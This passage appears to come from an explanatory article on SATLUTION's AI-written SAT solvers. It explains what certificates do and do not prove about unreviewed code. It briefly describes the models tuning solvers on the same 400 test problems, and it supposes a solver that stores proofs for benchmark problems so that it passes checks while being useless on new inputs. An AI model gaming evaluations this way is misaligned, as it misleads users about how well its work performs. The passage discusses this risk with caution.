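The overview SAtRes published in July 2026 lists the overall winners, including satsuma-iter+kissat, which won the Main track by solving 276 problems, but it includes no results for the AI categories.

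### One certified answer and the next input

Certificates suit unreviewed code because a user can check each answer without understanding the program that produced it. SATLUTION's solvers would take a lot of work to review by hand, because the models added more than 10,000 lines and the changes were so entangled that Yu and colleagues found it hard to measure the effect of any single change.

However, a certificate for one formula does not show that the solver will be right about the next. A fault may appear only on unusual inputs, such as a formula with a clause that contains both x and not-x. Solving 400 random formulas without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.75%. SATLUTION's record is weaker evidence, because the models had used the same 400 problems to improve the solvers. Users who want the guarantee have to check the certificate for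 every answer.

Certificates also don't show that a solver works well. A program that had stored proofs for well-known benchmark problems would pass every check but could still be useless on new formulas. SATLUTION's rules banned changes aimed at particular problems, and the results on the 2025 problems are better evidence that its solvers work more generally. Certificates can't show that unreviewed code does nothing harmful while it runs either, so a cautious user would run it in isolation.

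Philipp required a proof of correctness for each AI-written checker, because nothing later in the process would catch a checker's mistakes.
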